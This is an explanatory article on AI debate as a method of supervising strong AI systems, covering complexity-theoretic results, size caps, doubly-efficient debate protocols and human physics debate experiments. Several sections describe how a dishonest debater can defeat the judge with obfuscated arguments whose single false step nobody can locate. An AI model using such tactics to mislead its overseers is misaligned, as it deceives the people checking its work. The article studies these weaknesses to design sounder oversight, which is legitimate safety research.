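# Restricting AI debate to arguments a limited judge can check, and the questions this excludes

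## Why debate needs limits on the arguments it accepts

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for people to check directly. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue opposite sides of a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker program, picks the winner. The verdicts are used mainly for training. The winner is rewarded and the loser penalized, and over many debates the systems should learn that honest answers win. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). By convention, Alice defends a claim and Bob disputes it. The claim may be true or false, so either debater may be the honest one.

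"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind, and resigns. The debaters follow a single line of dispute instead of comparing the beaches, fares and February weather of every destination. Because each has a strong incentive to steer the dispute towards the other's weakest point, the judge also learns something about the lines they did not pursue.

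Debaters could narrow a technical dispute in the same way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical debate over a pull request, a batch of proposed changes to a program. Bob says that one function returns a wrong value on a certain input. Alice defends the function by tracing it step by step. Bob picks out one step, a call to a software library, and says that the library does not behave as Alice claims. She cites its documentation, and he answers that the version in use differs from the documented one. The judge then only has to look up a version number and does not need to understand the pull request.

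In general the argument forms a tree. Alice splits her claim into subclaims whose answers together settle it, which is called a decomposition. Bob picks a subclaim he thinks is false, Alice splits that one, and they repeat this until they reach a leaf, a subclaim simple enough for the judge to decide directly. With ten subclaims per split and six rounds, the full tree has a million leaves, and the judge looks at one. If Alice needs all her subclaims to be true, Bob has to expose only one false leaf. The result therefore depends on which branches he chooses. Beth Barnes, who studied debate at OpenAI, said in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP that a transcript is evidence for the winning answer only if the opponent played reasonably and raised the relevant criticisms.

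### What perfect debaters could settle

Irving and colleagues hoped that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," but said that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. They also asked what debate could achieve in theory if both sides played perfectly. To study this, they replaced the human judge with a fast algorithm and used terms from computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory problems require.

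A problem here means a family of yes-or-no questions. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length n, such as n². An algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps does not run in polynomial time. Three classes of problems matter here.

- P contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve.
- NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have a witness, a proposed solution or proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check, even if finding it is hard.
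- PSPACE contains the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. It includes perfect play in many two-player games.

Let the judge H be a polynomial-time algorithm and q the question. A judge working alone computes H(q) and can decide problems in P. If Alice may first supply a witness x, the judge computes H(q, x) and can decide problems in NP. If Bob may then reply with y, Alice wins exactly when ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) holds, meaning she has a statement x that wins whatever Bob replies. Each further turn adds a "there exists" or "for all". When the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the class is PSPACE. This gives the 2018 theorem that for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play yields the correct answer.

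A debate about counting primes shows how little the judge has to do. Alice states how many primes there are below 2ⁿ and how many are below the halfway point, and subtraction gives the number in the upper half. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob names a half where her figure is wrong. Alice splits that half in the same way, and Bob again picks a half with a wrong count. After about n rounds a single number remains, which the judge tests for primality. For n = 100, the range holds about 10³⁰ numbers and the debate lasts about a hundred rounds.

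The debaters now do all the difficult work. Alice must know the count, which takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps to compute by the best method Irving and colleagues cite, and Bob must know which half is wrong. The theorem assumes they know these things, because it places no limit on their computing power. Irving and colleagues list unlimited computing power among the assumptions a better theory would have to change, and they present the comparison with complexity classes only as an analogy. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) observe in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that finding the flawed subclaim, which is Bob's task, may take far more computation than producing the subclaims did.

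Later theory keeps the game but puts human judgement back in as an oracle, a black box that answers questions and reveals nothing else. This black box is part of the case for having two debaters. A theorem of complexity theory says that one all-powerful prover can convince a fast checker of any true answer to a PSPACE problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that this theorem fails once the computation can consult a black box, and that competition between provers can make efficient checking possible again.

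The rules of a debate, called a protocol, should have two properties. Completeness means that Alice can successfully defend a true claim, whatever Bob does. Soundness means that Bob can defeat a false claim, whatever Alice does. The 2018 game has both properties if the honest side can compute anything it needs.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how a team at OpenAI looked in late 2019 for rules that would let people without expertise get correct answers out of experts. Tests in which people debated physics problems exposed a series of loopholes. Better rules closed most of them, but Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* in 2020 that one remained. A dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Such an obfuscated argument is large and contains only a few wrong steps.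 Both debaters know its conclusion is false, but neither can say where it goes wrong.

Their example uses RSA-2048, a number with 2,048 binary digits that is the product of two large primes. Fast tests can show that a number is composite (not prime) without producing a factor, but nobody knows a comparably fast way for ordinary computers to find the factors. Suppose Alice falsely claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factors apart from itself. Bob replies that a primality test T finds the number composite, and he backs the test with a two-step proof: a lemma L is true, and L implies that T is always right when it identifies a composite. Alice picks a number X and responds with two steps of her own, that there is no prime factor below X and that there is none above X. Bob is sure that at least one of these statements is false, because his own argument is good, but to continue the debate he has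 to say which one.

As stated, Alice's pair of statements is a little too easy to attack. The larger prime factor always exceeds the square root of the number and the smaller one always falls below it, so for any X Bob could name a statement that is certainly false. The example works as intended if both statements concern only the smaller factor, and X splits the candidates, which run from 2 to the square root, into two sides that look equally likely to contain it. Exactly one statement is then false, and Bob has no idea which. If he could always tell, he would object to the statement about the half containing the factor, Alice would split that half at a new X, and after roughly a thousand such rounds only the factor would remain. Reliably choosing the correct half therefore amounts to factoring RSA-2048. If Bob guesses, his chance of having chosen correctly every time halves with each round.

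This is the same halving game as in the prime count, where Bob won because he knew from the theorem which half was wrong.

Alice can make the same complaint about Bob's primality proof, saying that it must contain a mistake she cannot locate. A judge who samples steps from the two arguments will see almost no difference, because every step of the honest argument is correct and so is almost every step of the dishonest one. To tell them apart, the judge has to check enough steps to find a rare error. If the judge can check that many, Barnes and Christiano remark, the debaters might as well write out their whole proofs for a checker to read.

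Barnes and Christiano do not believe that RSA-2048 would defeat a debate. The proof behind a primality test is short enough that Bob could probably persuade the judge that a mistake in it would be much easier to find than a factor. Alice's failure to find a mistake would then count against her. Judges could also refuse arguments that look like factoring problems. But Barnes and Christiano worry that an obfuscated argument need not have a recognizable form, and they give a recipe for constructing one in plain logic.

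Alice wants to defend a false statement F. She picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both A and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. She then defends each assertion the same way. For A, she picks another even-odds statement B and asserts both "B implies A" and that "B implies A" itself implies A. Both assertions hold if A is true, but if A is false, exactly one fails, and which one depends on B. Twenty rounds of this produce about a million final assertions, only one of which is false, and Alice doesn't need to know which.

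An experienced opponent may well suspect that something is wrong with such an argument, but that helps only if he can give the judge a reason. His suspicion may come from a feeling that problems of this sort usually have a cleaner solution, which rests on years of examples the judge has not seen. Banning long arguments in which every step matters would hurt honest debaters too, since many correct arguments take this form.

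There is little evidence that debaters can do this at will. Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown it by experiment. They had constructed and examined a number of these arguments, and judged that a debater could get good at producing them with practice. The theoretical half of the problem doesn't depend on such an experiment, because every real debater has finite computation.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that if debaters are limited to P, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA. This is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have a proof of polynomial length that a fast randomised checker can verify with a small probability of error. MA is roughly NP with coin flips. It lies inside PSPACE, and complexity theorists believe it is much smaller. Debate originally appealed because it might settle arguments of exponential size, which nobody could write down, but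 a proof in MA must be short enough to write out in full.

### Restricting the arguments or trusting what models have learned

Barnes and Christiano see two ways to supervise AI systems on decisions that such proofs can't cover. One is to find a restricted class of arguments whose flaws debaters can reliably identify. The other is to trust the representations and rules of thumb a model has learned from its training data, without verifying them by debate in each case.

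This choice rests on their working hypothesis that people come to know things either by reasoning step by step or by generalising from data. Debate was designed for step-by-step reasoning. In the interview with Filan, Barnes described a model that instead relies on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. The model could defend the rule by stating how well it did on each half of the training data and inviting its opponent to challenge either figure. But an efficient learner keeps the rule and not the examples, so neither debater would remember the cases, and an honest opponent is again unable to say which half contains the error.

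Restricting the class of arguments therefore excludes some questions. Barnes and Christiano expected it to exclude a lot, because they believed that many important decisions have no supporting argument small or robust enough to check. Similarly, human experts are entitled to 90 per cent confidence in many situations where they could not, in a reasonable time, write down an argument that a layperson could verify step by step. Christiano's ideas for the other route, "learning the prior" and "imitative generalisation", aim to find ways to trust how a model generalises. The main theoretical work on debate since 2020 has instead restricted the arguments.

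Four restrictions matter most. A size limit admits only arguments small enough that random checks would find a flaw if there were one. A full-trace requirement makes a debater write out every step of the reasoning in a form that a human could judge, so that the opponent can point to any step. A requirement of efficient honest play, the idea behind the doubly-efficient debate of 2023, admits only questions on which the honest side can win with polynomial computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computation. A stability requirement, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025 and Li and colleagues have since built on, admits only arguments whose conclusion holds unless a substantial share of the subclaims is wrong.

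## Capping the length and depth of an argument

Limiting an argument's size is the most direct of these restrictions. Size could mean any of three quantities, and limiting only one of them does not keep out obfuscated arguments.

The depth d of a decomposition is the number of times Alice splits a claim on the way down to a leaf. The width q is the number of subclaims in each split. Brown-Cohen and colleagues formally define depth and width in their 2025 paper on prover-estimator debate. The leaf effort is the work the judge must do to decide one leaf. The tree represents a proof with at most q^d parts, which nobody has to write out. Each leaf is a question to the human-judgement oracle about a few of those parts, and the answers at one level settle the claims at the level above.

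The same proof can be laid out as a deep, narrow tree or a shallow, wide one. A computation of 1,048,576 steps makes a tree of depth 20 if Alice splits it in half each time, depth 4 if she splits it into 32 pieces each time, and depth 2 if she splits it into 1,024. Irving and colleagues saw this flexibility as an advantage of debate. A long chain of argument becomes a shallow tree if a debater states the conclusion of the first half and the debaters then choose which half to discuss. But the same flexibility means that a limit on depth alone does little to limit the size of an argument.

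### Why a depth limit is not enough

Alice doesn't need a deep argument to defend the false claim that RSA-2048 has no factors. The earlier version used a long series of halvings, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe one with q intervals at each split, and one split is enough. Suppose the rules allow a depth of one, and Alice divides the candidates for the smaller factor into 1,000 intervals and claims that none of them contains it. There are about 10³⁰⁸ candidates, so each interval holds about 10³⁰⁵. Bob knows that one of the thousand claims is false but not which one, and the judge can't check any of them. If the intervals were short enough for the judge to check, Alice would need more of them than anyone could write down.

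A workable cap therefore has to limit all three quantities. If deciding a leaf takes the judge at most c units of work, deciding every leaf takes at most c × q^d. Alice must also lose if she uses up her splits before reaching leaves the judge can decide. The RSA lie fails under these rules, but an honest Alice would also fail if she tried to prove that a number of this size is prime by ruling out factors one interval at a time. She would instead have to run a primality test and prove that the test is reliable, which takes far fewer steps.

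Limiting the number of turns restricts which questions a debate can settle, even if the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the 2018 analysis by Irving and colleagues, a debate with a fixed number of turns n reaches only the nth level of the polynomial hierarchy, a ladder of complexity classes that has P at level zero and NP at level one. A debate can reach PSPACE only if the number of turns grows with the size of the question. Keeping a debate short also doesn't protect an honest debater with limited computing power. If Alice falsely says that a number has no factors and Bob has one turn to reply, he has to produce a factor, which may take more computation than he can do.

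Greater width can also require much more computation from the debaters. In prover-estimator debate, Bob assigns probabilities to all of Alice's subclaims instead of picking one to attack. With q subclaims, he has to represent a probability for each of the 2^q combinations of true and false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a bound on his computation that contains the factor q × 2^(3q), which is 128 at width 2 and more than 10 billion at width 10. They therefore keep the width constant as questions get longer.

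### One false leaf among many

The logical recipe in Barnes and Christiano's report shows how size hides an error. Alice starts from A and "A implies F", exactly one of which is false. From then on she can split any statement S by picking a new even-odds statement H and asserting two things:

- H implies S.
- (H implies S) implies S.

If S is true, both assertions are true. If S is false, exactly one of them is false, which is "H implies S" when H is true and "(H implies S) implies S" when H is false. A false S therefore produces exactly one false leaf, however many times Alice repeats the split.

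After two rounds there are four leaves. If Alice uses B to split A, and C to split "A implies F", the truth of A, B and C determines which leaf is false, as follows.

| A | Helper statement | The false leaf |
|---|---|---|
| false | B is true | B implies A |
| false | B is false | (B implies A) implies A |
| true | C is true | C implies (A implies F) |
| true | C is false | (C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F) |

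The nested implications can be rewritten as "or" statements. "B implies A" means that A is true or B is false, and "(B implies A) implies A" means that A is true or B is true. After k rounds, every leaf claims that at least one of k even-odds conditions holds. (Half of the leaves also include F as an alternative, but F is false.) With ten independent conditions, the chance that all of them fail is 1 in 1,024, so any single leaf is very likely to be true. The false leaf is the one whose ten conditions all fail. Bob could reach it in ten steps if he could settle the relevant helper statement at each split, but Alice has chosen statements whose truth he can only guess at even odds.

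At depth 5 the tree has 32 leaves, and a judge who spends a minute on each can check them all in about half an hour. At depth 10 it has 1,024 leaves. A judge who checks one at random has about a 0.1 per cent chance of finding the false leaf, and needs 512 distinct checks, or eight and a half hours, for an even chance. At depth 20 an even chance takes 524,288 checks, or roughly a year without a break.

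These figures assume that Bob can do no better than chance. If he can decide each leaf himself with little computation, he can check all 1,024 before he speaks and point the judge to the false one. The right size for a cap then depends more on how much computation Bob has than on the judge's patience. Barnes and Christiano reach a similar view. They think debate may still let people verify arguments too large to understand unaided, but that those arguments may have to be small relative to the computation used in training.

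### Writing out the whole argument

In the comments on Barnes and Christiano's report, a reader proposed a rule that uses this. Before the debate, each side writes a detailed argument in language the judge can understand, then reads the other's. During the debate, they may quote short passages from their opponent's text. An honest Bob looks for a contradiction or an unsupported statement. If he quotes a passage and says it lacks support, Alice has to answer with the sentences that support it. She can't split the claim into new subclaims, because her argument is already complete.

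Barnes told Filan that she had considered something similar, in which debaters would write down every claim they might need and then make moves only by referring to that list. She gave up on the idea because the list would have to cover a huge tree of possible exchanges, and an opponent would search for a question it didn't answer. The team instead let a debater question a saved copy of its opponent, taken when the opponent made a statement. The copy has no record of the later debate, so it can't choose whichever meaning of an ambiguous phrase has since become convenient. This doesn't help with errors that neither side can find.

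The reply to the reader's proposal was that it works and is probably close to how debate would run in practice. But it limits debate to questions whose argument, in the judge's language, is short enough for the debaters to write down. If the debaters run in polynomial time, this again reduces the questions debate can settle from PSPACE to MA.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues adapted MA to human judgement in 2023 by letting the randomised checker consult the human-judgement oracle. The checker must accept at least one witness with probability above two-thirds if the true answer is yes, and its probability of accepting any given witness must be below one-third if the true answer is no.

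A debater that runs for polynomial time can write only polynomially many words, so its finished argument is short enough to serve as a witness that a checker can read in polynomial time. An exponentially large argument, such as the halving tree for counting the primes below 2¹⁰⁰, is too long to write out. The judge must then rely on Bob to find the false branch without checking every branch, and an obfuscated argument prevents Bob from doing this.

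This still allows many problems. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call problems of this kind arguably the most important for oversight, since they include the case where an AI system proposes a plan and then argues, perhaps at great length, that the plan will have the desired effect. But producing the text can take a lot of work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that in the pull-request example, the debater who wrote the code would have to document how and why every piece works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. They call this "a significant sacrifice" compared with a debate that examines only the disputed part.

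### Whether a plain checker would do

If every step is written down and someone can check them all, it isn't obvious why two debaters are necessary. Barnes and Christiano raise this objection themselves, and imagine a model trained to imitate a human who reads and checks both proofs from start to finish.

The case for keeping the second debater is that the judge reads far less. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits of the question and the debate that a judge has to inspect. Suppose the answer comes from a circuit, a network of simple logic gates with two inputs each. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her record or names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the name of that gate, its claimed output and its two inputs. This takes log₂(s) + 3 bits for a circuit of s gates. For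 a million gates, the judge reads about 23 bits, while a checker working without the debaters would have to go through every gate.

The debaters could instead walk through the circuit gate by gate, each pointing in turn to the input that supports their side. The judge then reads one bit for each level of the circuit, however many gates it has, plus one at the end. For a circuit with a thousand levels and a million gates, the judge reads 1,001 bits, compared with 23 if Alice writes everything out first. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that if the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge must read at least log₂(n) bits, which is about 10 for a thousand bits of input. They also show that a judge who reads ℓ bits never needs a debate of more than 2^ℓ rounds, so limiting how much the judge reads also loosely limits the useful length of a debate.

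Their broadest theorem covers essentially everything in PSPACE, with a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. It assumes all-powerful debaters, so real debaters are still limited to MA. But it does show that the amount the judge reads need not be the bottleneck. A debate between real systems is limited by what they can write and how well they can search it for errors.

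Human judges make mistakes, unlike the judge in this model, who never misreads a gate. A dishonest Bob can search Alice's whole text for the correct step the judge is most likely to reject, so letting Bob choose which step is checked may do more harm than checking steps at random.

### What happened in debates about physics

Experiments with people suggest how much an ordinary argument requires of its judge. In the debates behind Barnes and Christiano's 2020 report, researchers and paid contractors argued about physics problems in front of judges who knew less physics. Judges recruited through Positly, an online recruitment service for studies, made poor decisions, at least partly because they were inattentive or reasoned badly. The team then introduced a screening test that required judges to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem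 wrong. This selected careful people who would still find the debates difficult. Another participant, who knew no more physics than the judges and never saw the debate, answered questions about what a problem's wording meant.

The problems included a train on a circular track, a ball on a string, and icebergs with different things inside them. For the icebergs, the debaters had to say what happens to the water level when they melt, a question Barnes described to Filan as deceptively tricky. In the structured format, each side made a set of claims and could object to the other's. One disputed claim became the topic of the next round, and the last round decided the winner.

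The dishonest debaters used an informal version of the logical construction. They looked for a subclaim that would probably be true if their answer was right, and about as likely to be true as false if their answer was wrong. The subclaim also had to be substantial enough to support the answer and sound like something an honest debater would say. After repeating this many times, they either were defending something true or had accumulated so many false assumptions that the answer followed easily. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they studied. In their published examples, they saw no easy way to find the flaw without examining every subquestion in the tree.

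That judgement comes from people who knew how the arguments had been built, and the report gives no figures for how often the tactic succeeded. A commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, and the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically. According to the same reply, the tactic may come more naturally to machine-learning models than to people, in which case human debates would understate the problem.

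The honest arguments were long too. Barnes and Christiano published two partial trees, and a tree already had around 30 nodes with less than half of it expanded. In the tree for a problem with three icebergs, only one branch had reached a leaf. One of its nodes was so poorly prepared that the honest side would probably have lost if the judge had examined it. To repair it, the debater would have had to go back and discuss all the forces on the iceberg, including its slight buoyancy in air.

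At the leaves of the argument tree, the two debaters often gave similar probabilities. The largest disagreement was between about 100 per cent and 96 per cent. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

The threshold is this high because small doubts add up. Suppose the finished tree has 60 necessary steps and the judge is 99 per cent sure of each. The chance that every step is right is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55 per cent, if the errors are independent. It is 99 per cent if the errors always occur together, and 40 per cent if they never overlap. To be 90 per cent sure of the conclusion, with independent errors, the judge would need about 99.8 per cent confidence in each step. A dishonest opponent can therefore leave the conclusion barely more likely than not by arguing that each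 step has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, without denying any particular one.

A cap at 30 steps would raise the 55 per cent to about 74, but these honest arguments would no longer fit.

### True conclusions that a cap excludes

A cap excludes every true conclusion that can only be supported by a long argument in the judge's language, however short the expert's own reasoning is. A physicist can settle the simplest iceberg question in one sentence: floating ice displaces its own weight of water, so the level stays the same when it melts. For a judge who doesn't know what displacement is, or why the displaced water weighs the same as the ice, the physicist has to expand that sentence into a tree of supporting claims. Barnes and Christiano think the same will happen with AI systems that have learned concepts people lack. A system may use those concepts to answer a question quickly, but have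 to defend its answer with a long argument that doesn't resemble its own reasoning, and it can't reliably find errors in that argument.

Which questions are excluded therefore depends on the judge. Someone who has studied mechanics can accept the physicist's sentence as a leaf, which may shrink a tree of 60 steps to five. Judges with better training or good reference material can handle more questions under the same cap. Training and reference material help only when the judge can learn or look up the missing knowledge, which may not be possible for an expert's feel for a problem.

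A size limit also excludes some long arguments that random checking could handle, because it depends only on the number of leaves and not on how many must be false for the argument to fail. If an argument with 1,024 leaves fails only when at least 100 of them are false, seven random checks have about an even chance of exposing a failure. An argument of the same size that fails when a single leaf is false can need 512 checks for the same chance.

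## Writing out every step, with an honest side of limited computing power

A size cap limits how much the judge has to check, but an argument under the cap can still contain an error that takes too much computation for an honest debater to find. In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit the honest debater's computation instead. They call a debate doubly efficient if the honest side can win with polynomial computation, even when its opponent has unlimited computation, and the judge does much less work than either.

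The motivating case is an AI system that drafts a law or a contract. Misplaced commas in such documents have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage has to be right. Having lawyers read a whole contract produces only one training example, at enormous cost. With a debate, they might only have to judge a few sentences.

The debaters start from a procedure M, a set of instructions that gives a yes-or-no answer after T steps. Some steps are mechanical, such as adding two numbers. Others need human judgement, which M gets from the human-judgement oracle. People with enough time could carry out all T steps themselves, and the debate should reach the same answer they would.

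### What an honest debater must be able to do

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a protocol by the time an honest debater needs, the time the judge needs, and the number of questions the judge puts to the oracle. The protocol has completeness c and soundness s, where c is more than one-half and s is less, if it meets two conditions:

- When the claim is true, an honest Alice wins with probability at least c against any Bob.
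- When the claim is false, any Alice wins with probability at most s against an honest Bob.

The opponent may have unlimited computation. For the debate to be doubly efficient, an honest debater must run in time polynomial in n, the length of the question. The judge's time may grow at most linearly in n and in the length of one oracle query. The number of oracle queries must grow more slowly than n, and ideally stays constant.

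The honest side has to be efficient in both roles. If Alice could defend true claims efficiently but Bob needed exponential time to refute false ones, Alice could win with obfuscated arguments, and training would reward her for them. In the opposite case, Bob could defeat a true claim by demanding support that Alice doesn't have enough computing power to produce, and training would reward him for objecting to everything.

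If a protocol meets the definition, an honest debater with limited computing power has a strategy that wins more than half the time. The definition doesn't guarantee that training will find that strategy.

Only the judge's queries take up people's time, because a debater that consults the oracle is predicting what a person would answer, using what it learned in training. After training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would run the debates without people, and users would trust Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw.

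### Halving a computation until one step remains

The simplest protocol assumes that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. It works on snapshots of the computation, each of which records the contents of the memory and the next instruction at one moment. Alice claims that M answers yes after T steps. She states what the snapshot halfway through looks like, and Bob says whether the error lies before or after it. Alice then gives the midpoint of the half he disputes, and they continue until two consecutive snapshots remain. The judge checks that single step, with at most one question to the oracle. A computation of a billion steps takes about 30 rounds. (The protocol as printed in the paper sends the debaters into the half Bob accepts, but the proof needs the half he disputes.)

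An honest Alice runs M once and reads off the snapshots. An honest Bob runs M from the start of the disputed stretch to its midpoint and compares the result with Alice's snapshot. If they differ, the error is in the first half; otherwise it is in the second.

This resembles Alice's halving of the possible factors of RSA-2048, but here Bob always knows which half to choose, because each subclaim describes the state of a computation he can run himself.

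If M uses S bits of memory, each honest debater needs O(T log T) time, and the judge needs O(S log T) time and makes O(1) oracle queries. O(·) means "at most a fixed multiple of", so O(1) is a number that doesn't grow with the question. The honest debaters do only slightly more work than it takes to run M, and the judge's work depends mainly on how much memory M uses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this with the best known protocol for a single prover, where the judge's time grows with the square of S. That protocol also doesn't work when M consults an oracle.

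### Naming one wrong step in a full trace

With a large memory, the halving protocol is still expensive for the judge, who has to check that every snapshot is valid. If a snapshot holds a million bits, 30 rounds produce 30 million bits. A simpler protocol avoids this by having Alice write everything down first:

1. Alice writes out the full trace of M.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, along with the earlier entries it depends on.
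3. The judge reads that step and those entries, and decides whether the step is correct, with at most one question to the oracle.

If Alice's trace is correct, she wins whichever step Bob points to. If it ends in the wrong answer, at least one step must be wrong. Bob finds the first wrong step by running M himself and looking for the first place where his trace differs from hers.

Each honest debater again needs O(T log T) time, and the judge makes O(1) queries. The judge's time falls to O(l log T), where l is the length of one oracle query, because the judge reads about l entries, each with an address of about log₂ T bits. For a billion-step computation with thousand-bit queries, the addresses total about 30,000 bits, regardless of how much memory the machine M uses.

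The theorem requires a rule called cross-examination. Under this rule, the judge can read selected parts of the debate, and all parties can question copies of a debater that can't communicate with one another. The saved copies in the physics debates served the same purpose. For language models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest querying the same model with the earlier messages removed.

### When people would disagree about a step

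Different people often answer the same question differently, and the same person may answer differently on another day. To allow for this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the oracle answer yes with some probability and no otherwise. Alice now claims that M would answer yes at least two-thirds of the time. If she is wrong, M would answer yes less than one-third of the time.

The debaters go through M one step at a time:

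1. Alice states the probability that the next entry in the trace is a yes.
2. Each side supplies a random number between 0 and 1, from a copy that can't see the other number. They add the two and drop any whole number from the sum.
3. The entry is a yes if the result is no larger than Alice's probability, and a no otherwise.
4. Bob may stop the debate if he thinks her probability is wrong. The judge then puts that one question to people many times, and Alice loses if the share of yes answers is too far from her figure.

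If Bob never stops the debate, the last entry decides the winner. Suppose Alice says the chance of a yes is 75 per cent and the random numbers are 0.62 and 0.71. They add up to 1.33, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.33. This is below 0.75, so the entry is a yes. As long as at least one of the numbers is random, the result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a dishonest debater can't influence it.

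Alice could still cheat by small amounts. If M has 1,000 judgement steps and she shifts every probability by a tenth of a percentage point, no single step looks wrong, but together the shifts might reverse the answer. The theorem therefore applies only to procedures that don't magnify small shifts too much. A procedure is K-Lipschitz at an oracle 𝒪 if, for every other oracle 𝒪′ and every question x,

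|P[M with 𝒪 answers yes to x] − P[M with 𝒪′ answers yes to x]| < K × (largest difference between 𝒪 and 𝒪′ on any query).

With K = 2, for example, shifting every human judgement by up to one percentage point changes the final probability by less than two points.

For such a procedure, an honest Alice wins on a true claim with probability at least 3/5, and a dishonest Alice wins on a false one with probability at most 2/5. The debaters need O(K²T log T) time, while the judge needs O(K² + l log T) time and O(K²) oracle queries. The number of human judgements therefore grows with the square of the procedure's sensitivity, K, but doesn't depend directly on its length, T. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the savings are substantial only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T.

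Repeating the debate can widen the gap between 3/5 and 2/5. If the debaters hold 101 independent debates and the majority decides, the honest side wins about 98 per cent of the time.

### A review of studies on caffeine

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the protocol with a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher writes a plan for a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier studies:

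1. Search the literature for studies of caffeine and learning in college students.
2. Leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, and keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks.
3. Combine the results with a random-effects model, a statistical method that allows the true effect to differ between studies.
4. Test which features of the studies explain the differences between their results.

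Alice carries out this plan, which is the procedure M, and documents each step, for instance by quoting the passages that led her to include a study. Most of the statistics can be checked by recalculating them. Whether a study has a clear flaw is a matter of judgement, so M queries the oracle about it.

Suppose Alice leaves out a study and says that 75 per cent of people would find a clear flaw in it. Bob thinks the figure is wrong and stops the debate. The judge shows the study and the alleged flaw to human raters. If the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 75 per cent, Alice wins, and otherwise Bob wins. Nobody has to review the other studies or redo the statistics.

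Alice's figure is a prediction about people, and it can be right whether or not the study is flawed. The debate therefore tests whether she followed the plan as human reviewers would have.

### How large a constant number of judgements can be

With K fixed, the number of human judgements is constant, but the constant in the published protocol is huge. The protocol sets d to 150 × K, rounded up, and has the judge collect 192 × d² × log 100 answers. The proof works only with the natural logarithm. With K = 1, d is 150 and the judge needs 192 × 22,500 × 4.605 answers, or about 19.9 million. At one minute per answer, settling one disputed step would take 166 years of full-time work.

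The number is so large because the judge tests Alice's probability to within 1/(4d), or one-sixth of a percentage point. In the caffeine review, she wins only if between 74.8 and 75.2 per cent of raters agree with her. A panel of 100 would have to split exactly 75 to 25, which happens only about 9 per cent of the time even if her figure is exactly right.

If people carried out M once themselves, they would need at most T judgements and would get the right answer more than two-thirds of the time, which is better than the 3/5 the debate guarantees. With the published constants, a debate therefore saves human effort only if M requires more than about 20 million judgements.

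Far fewer answers would be enough. The proof uses a loose bound on sampling error, and replacing it with Hoeffding's inequality, another standard bound, cuts the number of answers to one-sixth, or 3.3 million. The proof also works with d = 18, although the honest side's advantage is then smaller. Alice wins with probability at least 58 per cent on true claims and at most 45 per cent on false ones. Together, these two changes reduce the number of answers to about 48,000, which is still far more than anyone would use for an ordinary training example.

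K = 1 is also a favourable case. Suppose the caffeine review considers 40 studies. K is about 1 if the conclusion depends on one borderline study, but it can be close to 40 if leaving out any one of the studies would reverse the conclusion. The published protocol then needs 1,600 times as many answers, or about 32 billion. The worst case is an argument in which every step has to hold, because K can be as large as the number of steps.

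Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote out the proof in Lean, a programming language with a checker that verifies every step of a mathematical proof. The Lean version uses different constants, which they advise readers to trust in case of doubt, so the figure of 19.9 million applies only to the published protocol. It also takes its random numbers from an outside source instead of the debaters. According to the project's documentation, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, it proves that the protocol gives correct answers, but it measures time only in oracle queries and doesn't cover memory. Irving (2023) called the paper "just a baby step" in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*.

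### When Alice also writes the plan

The researcher could leave the plan to Alice and ask only whether caffeine improves learning. Alice then writes a plan, justifies each part of it, and carries it out. The plan and its justification are the witness, and M becomes an instruction to check that every step of the plan is clearly correct and then follow it. Bob can now attack the plan as well as its execution. If Alice justifies searching a single database by claiming that it contains every relevant trial, Bob can point to that claim as the wrong step.

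The earlier protocols also work with the witness as an extra input. If the oracle always gives the same answer to the same query, the debaters need O(T) time, the judge needs O(l log T) time, and the judge makes O(1) queries. If the answers vary, the bounds are the same as before: O(K²T log T) time for the debaters, O(K² + l log T) time for the judge, and O(K²) queries. The protocols can now settle the problems in MA with human judgement as an oracle, which are all the problems that a written argument can settle.

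The time limits don't include finding the witness. A good plan might take years of research to find, and the theorems apply only once Alice has it. If a good plan exists but she can't find it, she loses the debate even though her claim is true. A win for Bob therefore shows that Alice's plan failed, but other plans might still work.

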